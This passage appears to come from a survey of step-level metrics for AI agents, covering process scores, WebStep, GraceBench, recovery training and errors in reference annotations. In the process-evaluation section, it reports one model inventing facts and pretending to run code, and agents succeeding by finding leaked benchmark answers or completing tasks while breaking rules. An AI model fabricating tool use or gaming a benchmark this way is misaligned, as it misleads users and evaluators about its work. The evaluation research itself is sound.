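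A measure passed if it had a concordance above 0.5, had an absolute correlation with run length below 0.25, and left some variety among the highest-scoring runs. Seven measures passed, with concordances from 0.541 to 0.640. One deducts points for repeated commands, repeated errors, stopping early and never making a real edit. Another is based on whether the agent changes its action or its files after an error. Combining all seven raised the concordance to 0.732.

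| Rejected measure | What it scores | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking utility | share of changes of direction that led to progress | concordance 0.202 |
| File alignment | whether the agent's reasoning and actions concern the same files | concordance 0.238 |
| File cycles | share of moves between files that close a circle | concordance 0.479 |
| Word overlap | whether thoughts, actions and results use the same words | correlation with length 0.729 |
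| Explore, then edit | whether exploration gives way to editing over the run | 99.9% of the top runs had the same pattern |

The backtracking utility score was meant to separate useful changes of direction from aimless ones. It records a backtrack when the files an agent is working on don't overlap with those of the previous few steps. The backtrack counts as useful if the agent then narrows its search or makes a real edit within the same number of steps. The score is the fraction of backtracks that are useful.

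A concordance of 0.202 means that the successful run had the higher score in only about one pair in five, which is far worse than chance. If ties were rare, the failed run scored higher in almost 80% of pairs, and reversing the measure would predict success better than the seven accepted measures combined. But ties could account for part of the result, since runs with no backtracks or only useful ones are hard to tell apart on this score.

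Li and colleagues don't explain the result, but the definition suggests some reasons. It doesn't require the agent to return to anything, so opening an unrelated file for the first time counts as backtracking. The move counts as useful if an edit follows, even a wrong one, which favours a failing agent that keeps trying changes in one file after another. A successful agent may open other files to check its finished fix, and if no edit follows, that check can count as wasted. The result is therefore evidence against this formula, but much weaker evidence against the idea that some backtracking is useful.

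The file-cycle measure is closer to a plain count of returns, and its concordance of 0.479 suggests that cycling between files is a poor predictor of whether a run will succeed. A measure can fail this test and still describe a real difference between agents, because the test checks only whether the measure predicts the outcome.

The accepted measures helped with training. Li and colleagues trained copies of one model on 1,024 successful runs each. The copy trained on the runs with the highest combined scores solved 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.8% for randomly chosen runs and 21.8% for the lowest-scoring ones. Runs chosen by GPT-4o as a judge gave 28.4%, but judging all the eligible runs would cost an estimated $2,750, while the program needs well under a dollar of computing time. Li and colleagues trained each copy only once, and the gain over random selection is 14 of the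 500 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain.

### Rates computed from the log

*LiveClawBench* uses simpler rates that also need no reference path. Long, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LiveClawBench*, tested 17 agents on 134 personal-assistant tasks in working copies of email, shopping and calendar services, among others. They ran each task three times and computed these rates from the logs:

| Rate | Calculation | A case it misjudges |
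|---|---|---|
| Blind edits | writes to files the agent hadn't read ÷ all writes | creating a new file, which the agent couldn't have read |
| Verification | writes followed by a read or test within three steps ÷ all writes | one thorough test after a long series of edits |
| Recovery quality | errors after which the agent changed the arguments or the tool ÷ all errors | a second attempt that is worse than the first |
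| Loop intensity | longest series of calls to one tool ÷ all calls | reading ten different files in a row |
| Redundancy | calls identical to an earlier call ÷ all calls | checking repeatedly whether a job has finished |

In the lamp example, three of the agent's six calls were consecutive price checks, so its loop intensity is 3/6. Only one call was an exact repeat, so its redundancy is 1/6. Recovery quality measures whether the agent tried something else, whereas the recovery rates used for phone and desktop agents measure whether the agent got back to a correct path. It also depends on finding error words in the tool's output, so it misses a call that returns the wrong customer's record without an error message.

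Across the 17 agents, loop intensity had a correlation of −0.58 with the average task score. The correlations were weaker for blind edits (−0.37), recovery quality (+0.36) and verification (+0.35). With 17 agents, a correlation has to be about 0.48 or larger in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the correlation for loop intensity is that large, though the other three have the expected sign.

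Long and colleagues suggest using these behaviours as training targets. But the correlations compare whole models, and a stronger model may check its work more often and also solve more tasks for unrelated reasons. To test whether checking itself helps, researchers would have to make the same agent check more often and see whether its score improves.

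## What step-level metrics show that success rate hides

A step-level metric is worth the extra effort only if it distinguishes agents or runs that look equal by success rate. The largest tests of this come from two 2026 benchmarks, WebStep, which uses purpose-built websites, and GraceBench, which uses real phone apps.

### Finding the target and finishing the task

WebStep is the set of ten websites that Chung and colleagues built to log every meaningful step. Each site has 180 tasks, and the sites include a mail service, a shop and a housing portal. For every task, a program creates a set of items, exactly one of which satisfies the instruction. It often adds decoys that look right in a list but have a wrong detail that appears only on their own pages. In the lamp task, a decoy might have the right colour and price but the wrong seller.

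Chung and colleagues use the log to divide each task into two stages, finding the target and finishing the task. An agent has found the target if the last item page it opened before it first tried to finish the task was the right one. The finishing rate is the share of runs where the agent found the target and then completed the task, out of all runs where it found the target.

| Agent | Found the target | Finished after finding it | Success rate |
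|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 89.4% | 92.4% | 82.7% |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

The three small agents have similar success rates, but UI-TARS found the target more often than GUI-Owl and was less likely to finish the task afterwards. Multiplying the rates for the two stages almost reproduces the success rate (0.492 × 0.739 = 36.4% for UI-TARS), so the table also shows which stage lowers an agent's success rate more. UI-TARS would succeed on about 49% of tasks if it finished every task whose target it found, and on about 74% if it found every target and finished at its current rate. The 74% is optimistic, since the targets it misses probably belong to harder tasks, but finding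 the target is still its bigger problem.

On the accommodation site, UI-TARS found the target in 51.1% of tasks but finished only 17.4% of those. On the other nine sites together, it finished about 81% of the tasks where it found the target. Most of the weakness is in making bookings, but a developer who saw only the average might try to improve finishing in general.

Individual runs can show what kind of fix an agent needs. On a coding forum, Fara found the right answer and tried to upvote it, but clicked a block of code next to the button. On a site for code projects, it tried to filter by the language TypeScript, but clicked the word "TypeScript" in a project's description. Both runs failed. The first needed a more accurate click, and the second needed a better reading of the page.

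Chung and colleagues define success leniently, so a run also passes if the agent reached the right item with enough information but didn't take the final action. They chose this rule because some agents stop on purpose. In one run, Fara found the right apartment, reached the "Confirm and pay" page and stopped, as it was trained to do. UI-TARS ended 27.7% of its runs with the required final action, compared with 39.7% for GUI-Owl. These figures aren't strict success rates, because some runs continued after the task was complete. Still, a stricter rule might distinguish the three small agents without any step-level metrics.

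The number of decoys also affects how far apart two agents appear. With one decoy, Fara found the target in 64.1% of tasks and GUI-Owl in 43.6%. With three, they were nearly equal, at 32.8% and 32.3%. But the gap between Claude and Qwen3.5 grew from 20.5 points to 38.4.

### Skills an agent uses and skills it needs

Chung and colleagues sort the logged actions into five skills: searching, filtering, navigating, inspecting an item and taking the final action. For each task, they list the skills that appear in a shortest solution and check which of these the agent used at least once.

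On the coding forum, Claude and OpenAI's agent had similar success rates (77.8% and 79.4%). Claude navigated in 73% of the tasks whose reference solution included navigation, compared with 43% for OpenAI's agent, but it inspected items less often (92% versus 99%). Chung and colleagues suggest training Claude on more examples of inspection.

That advice assumes the agent needed every skill in the reference solution, and the shopping site results suggest otherwise. In tasks where the reference solution used a filter, Claude used one 21% of the time and GUI-Owl 85%. Yet Claude completed 82.8% of all shopping tasks and GUI-Owl 12.8%. An agent can often succeed without the filter, as run C did in the lamp example. The measure also gives full credit for a badly chosen filter, because it records only whether the agent used a skill, not whether using it helped.

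### Where failed runs part from successful ones

Chung and colleagues compare failed and successful runs on the same task to find where failures begin. A program finds the last state that two runs shared before they separated and checks what each agent did next.

- **Wrong branch:** both agents continued, but with different actions.
- **Premature finish:** the failing agent took the final action while the successful one kept looking.
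- **Delayed finish:** the successful agent took the final action while the failing one continued.

Every agent's most common first step on a wrong branch was opening an item's page, at 33 to 79% of cases. GUI-Owl went wrong by applying a filter in 31% of its cases, while Fara and UI-TARS often went back to searching. When the small agents finished too early, 10 to 16% of the actions they skipped were searches, compared with 1 to 3% for the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

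These comparisons show where two runs differ, but the first difference may not be the mistake that caused the failure. Opening a decoy's page is often the only way to rule it out, and the reference solutions open as many as two decoy pages. A failing agent may therefore have made a sensible check at that point and gone wrong later. The method also requires a successful run, so it can't explain failures on tasks that no agent completes.

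WebStep gives up some realism to get an exact log. Its sites have no slow loading, personalised recommendations or changing content, and the 1,800 tasks come from 105 templates. The comparison between agents is also slightly uneven, because Claude received a list of page elements with each screenshot while the others received only screenshots. Claude's lead may therefore come partly from better access to the page.

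### Detours inside successful runs

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on real phone apps, including TikTok and the map service Amap. They couldn't log the apps' internal states, so they first had an AI agent explore ten apps and record which actions led from one screen to another. After manual review, the interface graphs contained 2,909 states and 3,116 actions. For each of GraceBench's 169 tasks, the researchers selected the part of the graph that leads to the goal, including alternative routes.

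During a run, the system records a video of the phone. An AI evaluator matches the screens before and after each action to the graph and gives the step one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| On path | the step follows an accepted action | filtering to blue |
| Stagnation | nothing meaningful changes | tapping a button that doesn't respond |
| Deviation | the step leaves the accepted part of the graph | opening the wrong lamp |
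| Recovery | the step returns to it | going back to the list |

The deviation rate is the share of steps labeled as deviations, excluding waiting and the final declaration that the task is complete. For run A, it is 1/7, or 14%.

Eleven models attempted every task twice, once with only the goal and once with step-by-step instructions. This produced 3,718 runs of up to 15 actions each. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51.24%) contained at least one deviation or loop. In 126 of them, the agent never left the accepted routes but still looped.

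That figure makes successful runs sound worse than they were, because one wrong step is enough to put a run in this group. With step-by-step instructions, deviations made up an average of 8.9% of the steps in successful runs and 30.7% in failed runs. In a successful run of eight steps, 8.9% is less than one step.

Labelling errors can also inflate the figure, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 2% of correct steps, about 13% of flawless seven-step runs would appear to contain a deviation.

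Zhang and colleagues had people check 3,487 steps from 313 runs without seeing the automatic labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of steps on which the two sets of labels agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.77 for recoveries, 0.80 for deviations and 0.87 for loops.

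If the evaluator and the human reviewers each label 20% of steps as deviations, they would agree by chance on 68% of steps (0.2² + 0.8²), so a κ of 0.80 means they actually agree on about 94%. That is good enough to compare averages over thousands of steps, but in a single run of ten steps there is a fair chance that at least one label is wrong. The audit also excludes the two models trained specifically to operate software, because their runs came without video.

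### Same outcome, different path

Zhang and colleagues then compared pairs of models that had attempted the same task with the same instructions, reached the same outcome and covered the same share of the required actions. In 23% of the successful pairs, the deviation rates differed by at least 20 percentage points. Recovery ability, which combines how often and how quickly an agent recovers, differed by at least 0.2 in 53% of these pairs.

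The differences in recovery ability are less striking than they look, because taking two steps to recover instead of one counts as a large gap. The deviation result is stronger because a 20-point gap in an eight-step run means about two extra wrong steps.

The most successful model was not the best at recovering. These are the results for five of the eleven models with step-by-step instructions:

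| Model | Success rate | Deviation rate | Deviations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | 12.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.8% | 7.4% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.7% | 19.3% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.7% | 22.9% | 69.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10.1% | 51.5% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol also had the lowest recovery ability with both kinds of instruction, at about 0.45. This may be partly because its mistakes were harder to undo. UI-TARS, by comparison, deviated on half of its steps, and many of those mistakes were probably easy to undo.

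### Stable rankings

A difference between models matters more if it also appears on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues split the 169 tasks into halves 1,000 times, ranked the models on each half and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Step-by-step instructions | Goal only |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation rate | 0.95 | 0.92 |
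| Loop burden | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Recovery success rate | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Recovery latency | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Recovery ability | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The ranking of the eleven models by deviation rate is very stable, but it is mostly the same as their ranking by success rate. In the published averages, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.94 with step-by-step instructions and 0.88 with only the goal. The deviation rate therefore adds little to the success rate for choosing between these models. It is more useful for explaining why a particular run was slow or failed.

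The recovery success rate gives a fairly stable ranking of the models, but that ranking's correlation with the success ranking is about −0.6 when models get step-by-step instructions and −0.2 when they get only the goal. It therefore measures something that the success rate misses, although that may be how hard each model's mistakes are to fix as much as how good the model is at fixing them. Recovery latency is too unstable to rank the models reliably.

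### Do detours matter?

Some deviations seem to do no harm. Without step-by-step instructions, the share of steps on which agents deviated was 5.2 percentage points higher, and their coverage of the required actions was 3.0 points lower. Yet they completed 655 of 1,859 tasks, compared with 639 when they had the instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, coverage fell from 73.9% to 62.6% while the success rate stayed exactly the same, so some of the actions in the graph were evidently not needed.

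Returning quickly to an accepted route after a deviation is associated with success. Zhang and colleagues checked whether agents returned within three decisions of their first deviation. They matched runs by task, instructions, the point of deviation and how much the agent had already done. Agents succeeded in 25.9% of runs when they returned within three decisions, compared with 12.8% when they didn't.

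Zhang and colleagues warn that the link between recovery and success may not be causal. Small mistakes are easier to recover from than serious ones, and they are also less likely to ruin the task. Recovery doesn't guarantee success either, since only 408 (31.4%) of the 1,301 runs in which the agent recovered from every deviation succeeded. After accounting for whether an agent recovered, the researchers found no clear benefit from recovering faster. This is a reason to prefer recovery success rate to recovery ability, which also rewards speed.

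There is stronger evidence that detours make runs longer. Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model to predict the number of steps in a run and its duration from the outcome, the coverage, the AI model and the expected length of the task. Adding the deviation rate, loop burden and recovery ability reduced the squared prediction error by 15% for steps and 12% for time.

The result for steps is partly circular because the number of steps is the denominator of both the deviation rate and the loop burden. Time is a better test because it isn't in any of the formulas, though runs with more steps tend to take more time. Time also varies with the speed of the model and the phone.

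### Comparing agents with a human's path

An evaluator can also compare an agent's actions with recorded human steps, without mapping the software. For *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, Orit Shahnovsky and Rotem Dror completed 794 of WebArena's 812 browser tasks themselves and wrote down every step. They tested two agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One chose each action after looking at the current page, while the other wrote a complete plan first and followed it. An LLM judge matched the agents' actions with the human ones.

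| | Step-by-step agent | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 38.4% | 36.3% |
| Human steps performed | 82% | 58% |
| Human steps performed, completed tasks only | 89% | 63% |
| Average length of a run | 15.0 steps | 20.2 steps |

The human runs averaged 7.9 steps. If each matched human step corresponds to one agent step, about 43% of the step-by-step agent's actions matched the recording (0.82 × 7.9 / 15.0), compared with about 23% for the planning agent. These estimates are rough because they combine averages over all tasks, but the two agents appear to differ much more in their paths than in their success rates.

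One example helps explain the gap. The task was to find the walking time between two universities, then a driving time to the airport. The planning agent left out the step of switching the map to walking directions because it wrote the plan before seeing that the map was set to another mode of travel.

But following the human less closely isn't always a fault. On the tasks the planning agent completed, the judge matched only 63% of the human's steps to the agent's. The rest were either unnecessary or done in a way the judge failed to match.

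The success rates also contain an unexplained inconsistency. The study reports separate rates for five kinds of website, all below 13%, which can't average to 38% or 36%. The two agents are close in both sets of figures, so the contrast with their step scores probably holds, but the exact success rates are unreliable.

### Successes that skip steps

An agent can also succeed by skipping steps it should have taken. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, tested this with 15 research questions from GAIA and five new ones. For each question, they wrote a checklist of yes-or-no items about how the agent should work, such as whether it looked up a fact rather than recalling it from memory. An LLM judge read the full log of each run, and the compliance score was the share of items the agent satisfied, with riskier items weighted more heavily.

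One of the new questions asked how many points drivers over 28 scored in a certain Formula 1 race. Its checklist had 12 items.

| Model | Compliance | Answer | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | right | added up the points without the code tool |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | wrong | made a mistake about which drivers were over 28 |
| o3-mini | 25 | wrong | invented the next race and pretended to run code |

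The success rate scores the two wrong answers the same, although GPT-4.1-mini did nearly all the research and o3-mini fabricated much of its own. On the GAIA questions, o3-mini gave one more correct answer than GPT-4.1-mini (6 against 5), but its compliance score was lower (44 against 70). Gritta and colleagues saw agents find leaked answers to benchmark questions online, which lets an agent succeed without doing the research.

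The study used 20 questions and three models from 2025, so it demonstrates the method more than it measures how common such shortcuts are. The judge, GPT-4.1, seems adequate for the purpose, since it agreed with human annotators on 95.6% of the GAIA items and 98.1% of the new ones.

Deciding which omissions matter is harder. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for adding up a few numbers without a tool, although its total was right. An organisation handling medical or financial data may have good reasons to require the tool, but most users would not count skipping it as an error.

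Strict checklists can flag almost every successful run. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), 175 of 240 runs passed every check of their final numbers, but 162 of those (92.6%) failed at least one other check. The study doesn't grade these failures by severity. When nine in ten successful runs are flagged, the flags are of little help in choosing which ones to review.

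Process checks are more informative when they test rules that the agent had to follow. Cao and colleagues recalculated their customer-service results without the corrupt successes, in which the agent completed the task but broke a rule. The share of tasks that the three models completed on all four attempts fell from 18–58%, depending on the model and the type of business, to 2–24%, and the order of the models changed. A company choosing between these models could therefore make a different choice after seeing the process scores.

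### From diagnosis to better agents

Finding a weakness doesn't show that fixing it will raise the success rate. Chung and colleagues suggest, for instance, that Fara should gather more information before the final action, but they didn't train a version that does so.

Bu and colleagues ran such a test. They had found that agents recovered least often from mistakes in planning and in judging their own progress, which existing training data rarely covered. So they let agents make mistakes on 20,000 practice tasks, had them try again from the point of failure, and collected the steps that led to a recovery. They then trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100,000 steps each and tested them on OSWorld's desktop tasks.

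| Training steps | Success after a planted mistake | Normal success rate | Success on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| human steps without recoveries | 10.4% | 15.3% | 7.8% |
| 90% the same, 10% recoveries from human mistakes | 11.5% | 16.1% | 8.4% |
| 90% the same, 10% recoveries from agents' mistakes | 19.5% | 18.8% | 11.6% |

All three copies had the same amount of training data, so the gains come from what the data contained. Learning from agents' own mistakes almost doubled the success rate after a planted mistake, but raised the normal success rate by only 3.5 points, or about 13 of the 369 tasks. This is direct evidence that training an agent on a weakness found by step-level testing can improve it.

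The tests also helped to show whether poor recovery came from failing to notice mistakes or from failing to carry out actions correctly. GPT-5.1 recognised 33.9% of the planted mistakes by itself and 34.6% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates click targets. But when it took over right after a mistake, its success rate was 23.4% alone and 55.8% with Jedi-7B. The difference in success came from carrying out the actions, so training GPT-5.1 only to notice more mistakes would not have addressed it.

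Too much recovery training can lower the success rate. When Bu and colleagues drew all the training steps from agents' runs, the normal success rate peaked at 21.4% with 10% of the steps devoted to recovery. At 30%, it fell to 14.8%, lower than with no recovery steps. Bu and colleagues suggest that too many recovery steps lead to ineffective reflection. Even their final agents sometimes wasted steps reconsidering their work.

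## Errors and gaps in the reference annotations

A fault in the reference annotation can lower a good agent's score or raise a bad one's. In the lamp task, for example, Run C put the right lamp in the cart, but its key-step coverage was 3/5 because it never used the filter or the sort button.

### Required steps and acceptable steps

The simplest fix is to mark the filter and sort steps as optional. That leaves three required steps: search for desk lamps, open the cheapest blue one, and add it to the cart.

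| Run | Coverage, five required steps | Coverage, three required steps | Precision, only required steps count | Precision, optional steps count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/5 | 3/3 | 3/7 | 5/7 |
| B | 3/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| C | 3/5 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

With the shorter list, coverage separates the failed run B from the successful run C. But the same list gives misleading precision scores, because A and B lose credit for filtering and sorting, which were sensible steps. The annotator therefore needs one list of the steps that every solution must include, for measuring coverage, and a longer list of all the steps that a solution may include, for measuring precision.

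If the list of required steps includes an unnecessary one, any agent that skips it gets a lower coverage score. If the list of acceptable steps leaves out a valid step, agents that take it get lower precision. An agent that completes the task by an unlisted route may also be scored as having left the path and never recovered.

Even three required steps may be too many, since an agent could find the desk lamps through the shop's menu instead of searching. Describing a state instead of an action, as WindowsWorld does, would allow either route. The list of acceptable steps is harder to complete because nobody can foresee every sensible action.

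Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call this problem "partial verifiability". They train agents on human recordings, which contain only one action for each screen. An action that matches the recording is valid if the label is right, but one that doesn't match could be a mistake or a valid alternative. Let M be the share of steps that match and η the share that are valid but different. Then the true share of valid steps is M + η, but offline evaluation measures only M.

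Suppose agent P matches the recording on 80% of steps and takes a valid alternative on another 15%, while agent Q matches on 90% and is wrong on the rest. Q scores ten points higher, but P makes half as many mistakes (5% against 10%).

Yang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on J, the chance that an agent completes a task in live use:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps. C measures how far the agent strays from the recordings. It is the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a screen at a given step to how often that screen appears in the recordings. The proof assumes that every failed run contains at least one invalid action. With five steps and C = 1, the formula guarantees a success rate of at least 75% for P and 50% for Q. At C = 4, it guarantees nothing for either agent. The formula is therefore too loose to predict success rates, but it shows why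 M alone can mislead.

### Wrong and unclear labels

A recorded action can also be simply wrong. AndroidControl, a widely used collection of about 15,000 recorded phone tasks, has many such errors. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, sorted its faults into three classes:

| Fault | Share of samples | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 24.13% | find inspiration in one artist's work on DeviantArt, with no hint of where to look | name the section of the app to explore |
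| Several valid actions | 8.12% | the recording types a recipe search, so clicking the search bar first counts as wrong | accept both actions |
| Wrong label | 37.63% | the search results are already on the screen, but the label is "swipe left" | accept a click on a relevant result |

They corrected the benchmark in two stages. They first changed the scoring rule to accept a click anywhere inside the target's box, because the original rule compared the click with one recorded point, often with no tolerance. They then looked for faulty tasks among those that three different agents all failed. An LLM reviewed each of these tasks, named the cause and proposed a new instruction or a new reference. Human experts checked a large random sample of the proposals.

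Scores on the hard part of the benchmark rose at both stages:

| Model | Original | Box rule | Box rule and corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |
| InfiGUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% |

Leung and colleagues define success as getting every step of a task right, but these figures look more like shares of single steps. Qwen3-VL chose the right type of action 88.2% of the time on the final version. Tasks average 5.5 steps, so at that rate only about half would have no wrong action type if errors were independent (0.882^5.5 ≈ 0.50).

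For every model, the box rule accounts for more than 60% of the total gain, so the strict treatment of clicks seems to have lowered agents' scores more than the faulty tasks did. The result for Qwen3-VL is less clear because its share of correct action types rose from 67.3% to 82.9% at the first stage, and a new rule for clicks shouldn't affect action types. Something else in its evaluation probably changed too.

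The second stage could raise the scores of the three reviewing agents but hardly lower them, because it covered only tasks that all three had failed. If an agent got credit for reproducing a wrong label, nobody reviewed that task. Some corrections also made the task easier, because once the instruction names the right section of an app, the task no longer tests whether the agent can find it.

### Two estimates of the error rate

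Leung and colleagues give inconsistent totals for the flawed part of the benchmark, about 30% in one place and over 70% in another. The most likely explanation is that the shares in the table of faults refer only to the tasks that all three agents failed. Qwen3-VL alone succeeded on 71.7% of the hard samples under the box rule, so all three agents can have failed on at most 28.3%. If about 70% of those had faults, they would make up at most 20% of the hard samples.

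Yang and colleagues also estimate that about 20% of AndroidControl's steps have errors in their action types or coordinates. They had Qwen3-VL-32B check whether the actions in 500 recorded steps matched their short written descriptions, such as "click the confirm button". The model rejected 102 of them (20.4%).

The two results count different things, although they seem to agree. Comparing an action with its own description can reveal a misplaced click, but not an unclear goal or a valid alternative action. Starting from tasks that every agent failed can reveal all three faults, but it misses wrong labels that some agent reproduced. Both methods also relied on a model's judgement. "About a fifth" is therefore a reasonable working figure for AndroidControl, though it may not apply to other datasets.

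If 20% of the reference labels were wrong, a perfect agent that never reproduced a wrong label would match only 80% of steps in offline scoring. If the errors were spread at random, it would match every step in only about 29% of tasks (0.8^5.5, assuming 5.5 steps per task). This figure would be higher if the errors clustered in certain tasks.

The loss is smaller for weaker agents, because they would have failed some of the faulty tasks anyway. If 20% of the samples were faulty and the three reviewing agents had failed all of them, fixing the faults could have raised each agent's score by up to 20 points. The actual gains at the second stage were 3 to 5 points.

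A wrong label can also make a mistake count as correct. Suppose the annotator of the lamp task misread a price and recorded the lamp that run A opened by mistake as the right one. Opening that lamp would then count as correct, while going back, opening the lamp the user wanted and adding it to the cart would all count as wrong. Run A's precision would fall from 5/7 to 4/7 and its coverage of the five key steps from 5/5 to 4/5, even though it did what the user wanted.

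### Steps that resist labelling

Some steps are hard to label even for an expert who watches the whole run. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) provides human labels for testing LLM judges on desktop tasks. It defines a correct step as one that raises the run's chance of success, an incorrect step as one that lowers it, and a redundant step as one that leaves it unchanged. The team found redundant steps much harder to identify reliably than incorrect ones, and less harmful, so it left most of them out.

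The definition helps to explain the difficulty, because the effect of a step depends on how many steps are left and which agent continues the run. Checking a price twice wastes one step, which hardly matters if the agent has 50 left but makes the run fail if it has only enough left to finish. A strong agent can also recover from a mistake that would make a weak one fail.

Action precision needs a label for every step, although a test for judges can reasonably leave out redundant steps. Suppose a 20-step run has 10 correct, 4 incorrect and 6 redundant steps. Its precision is 10/20 (50%) if redundant steps count as wrong, 10/14 (71%) if the evaluator leaves them out, and 16/20 (80%) if they count as acceptable.

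The team labelled only 346 steps from 272 runs, choosing the ones that mattered most. The 182 good steps advanced the task in ways that weren't obvious, while the 164 bad steps looked reasonable but did serious harm. The 53% share of good steps therefore doesn't measure the agents' precision.

Some of the bad steps come from successful runs, and some of the good steps come from failed ones. A's wrong turn and B's search in the lamp example would be examples. Including these steps prevents a judge from scoring well just by working out whether the run succeeded.

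Labels can also depend on whether the judge is given the rest of the run. GLM-4.5V, the best single model in the tests, correctly labelled 89.0% of the good steps but 44.5% of the bad ones when it was given each run only up to the step being judged. When it was given the whole run, it correctly labelled 66.1% of the good steps and 67.7% of the bad ones. The two tests also used different prompts, so the extra context may not explain the whole difference.

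Human annotators also need a rule for whether to judge a step by what the agent knew at the time or by how it turned out. Opening the cheapest lamp's page was reasonable, but it didn't help because blue was sold out. Two careful annotators could label that step differently without either making a mistake.

### Human paths are not always the shortest

A human recording may contain detours or miss a shortcut. If the person opened an unnecessary page and the annotator kept that step, an agent that goes straight to the target gets lower coverage. A long recording also makes agents look more efficient.

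Guan and colleagues measured how much step counts vary between annotators in ComponentBench by having two more people record 278 of the tasks in the same way as the original annotator. Depending on the pair, two annotators took the same number of steps on 71 to 84% of these tasks, and the average difference was 0.32 to 0.64 steps.

On average, each person took 1.05 times as many steps as the median of the other two. On the tasks they solved, the agents took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many steps as the human median, depending on the model and how it controlled the page. Differences between people are therefore too small to explain the agents' extra steps.

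The human step count is less reliable as a pass mark for individual tasks, because a different annotator would have set a different limit on 16 to 29% of them. Half of the tasks need at most two human steps, so a difference of one step can easily decide whether an agent passes.

People would probably differ more on longer tasks, which offer more choices. Guan and colleagues call their recordings practical references and don't claim they are optimal. They also note that agents with access to a page's underlying structure may have shorter routes than someone using a mouse and keyboard.

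### References go out of date

Key steps for live software can become impossible when the software changes. If the lamp shop removed its sort button, an agent could score at most 4/5 on the original list of key steps, even if it bought the right lamp.

For *WebCanvas* (2024), Pan and colleagues stored details of every recorded action so that a program could replay the recording and report steps that no longer worked. People also rechecked the key nodes periodically.

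*PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents, adds a second test because a redesigned page can break a recording without making the task impossible. If fewer than three replays reach their recorded final pages, a strong model tries the task with the target stated explicitly. The task stays in the benchmark if the model succeeds.

A reference path can therefore become outdated while its task is still valid. Long lists of key steps are especially likely to contain a broken check. If each check had a 3% chance of breaking within a year, independently of the others, a list of five would have a 14% chance of containing at least one broken check by the end of the year, and a list of 27 would have a 56% chance.

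Some tasks in live-web benchmarks expire. *Back to Basics* (2026) removed 107 of the 643 tasks (17%) in WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark, classing 48 as impossible and 16 as having outdated text. The paper also moved the dates in 64 flight and hotel tasks forward by three years because the original dates had passed.

The same researchers removed 20 of the 300 tasks (7%) in Online-Mind2Web. Nine of the benchmark's websites blocked their network, so bot checks probably caused many of these removals.

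Removing these tasks can change scores considerably. One agent's score rose from 60.3% on all the WebVoyager tasks to 69.2% on the reduced set, but only from 25.7% to 26.1% on Online-Mind2Web. The judge accepted 17 of the agent's runs on the 107 removed WebVoyager tasks, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge was wrong.

Reference answers can also go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026) examined 100 live-web tasks and found 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the website or relied on a different definition. Another 16 involved sites that the researchers couldn't reach. The paper suggests storing a dated screenshot with each answer as evidence.

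All these figures are for tasks and answers, so they probably understate how quickly key steps expire. Measuring this rate directly would require repeating the same tests over long periods, which *TimeWarp* (2026) describes as essentially impractical on the live web.

Benchmarks that check only the result are less exposed to such changes. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), for example, checks the information an agent finds and lets the agent choose its own sources. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a benchmark with 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that its makers recheck by hand. They publish each change as a new version and archive the old one, so earlier scores can still be interpreted.

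Without such a policy, each evaluator may repair a benchmark differently. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that WebVoyager's creators have not actively maintained it. The developers of the agent Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, made tasks easier, for example by lowering the required rating for a cookie recipe from five stars to at least 4.5. Two agents' WebVoyager scores may therefore be based on different sets of tasks.

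### Agreement does not show completeness

Evaluators often support their labels by showing that two people agree. Fan and colleagues' annotators, for instance, agreed on 89.1% of steps. Agreement shows that people apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule allows every valid route. If two annotators both filter and sort before buying a lamp, they would agree perfectly on the original five key steps but still be wrong about what the task requires.

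The same limit applies to Zhang and colleagues' audit of GraceBench, in which Cohen's κ for deviations was 0.80. If the interface graph lacks a route and the reviewers don't think of it either, they will agree with the automatic label that the agent deviated.

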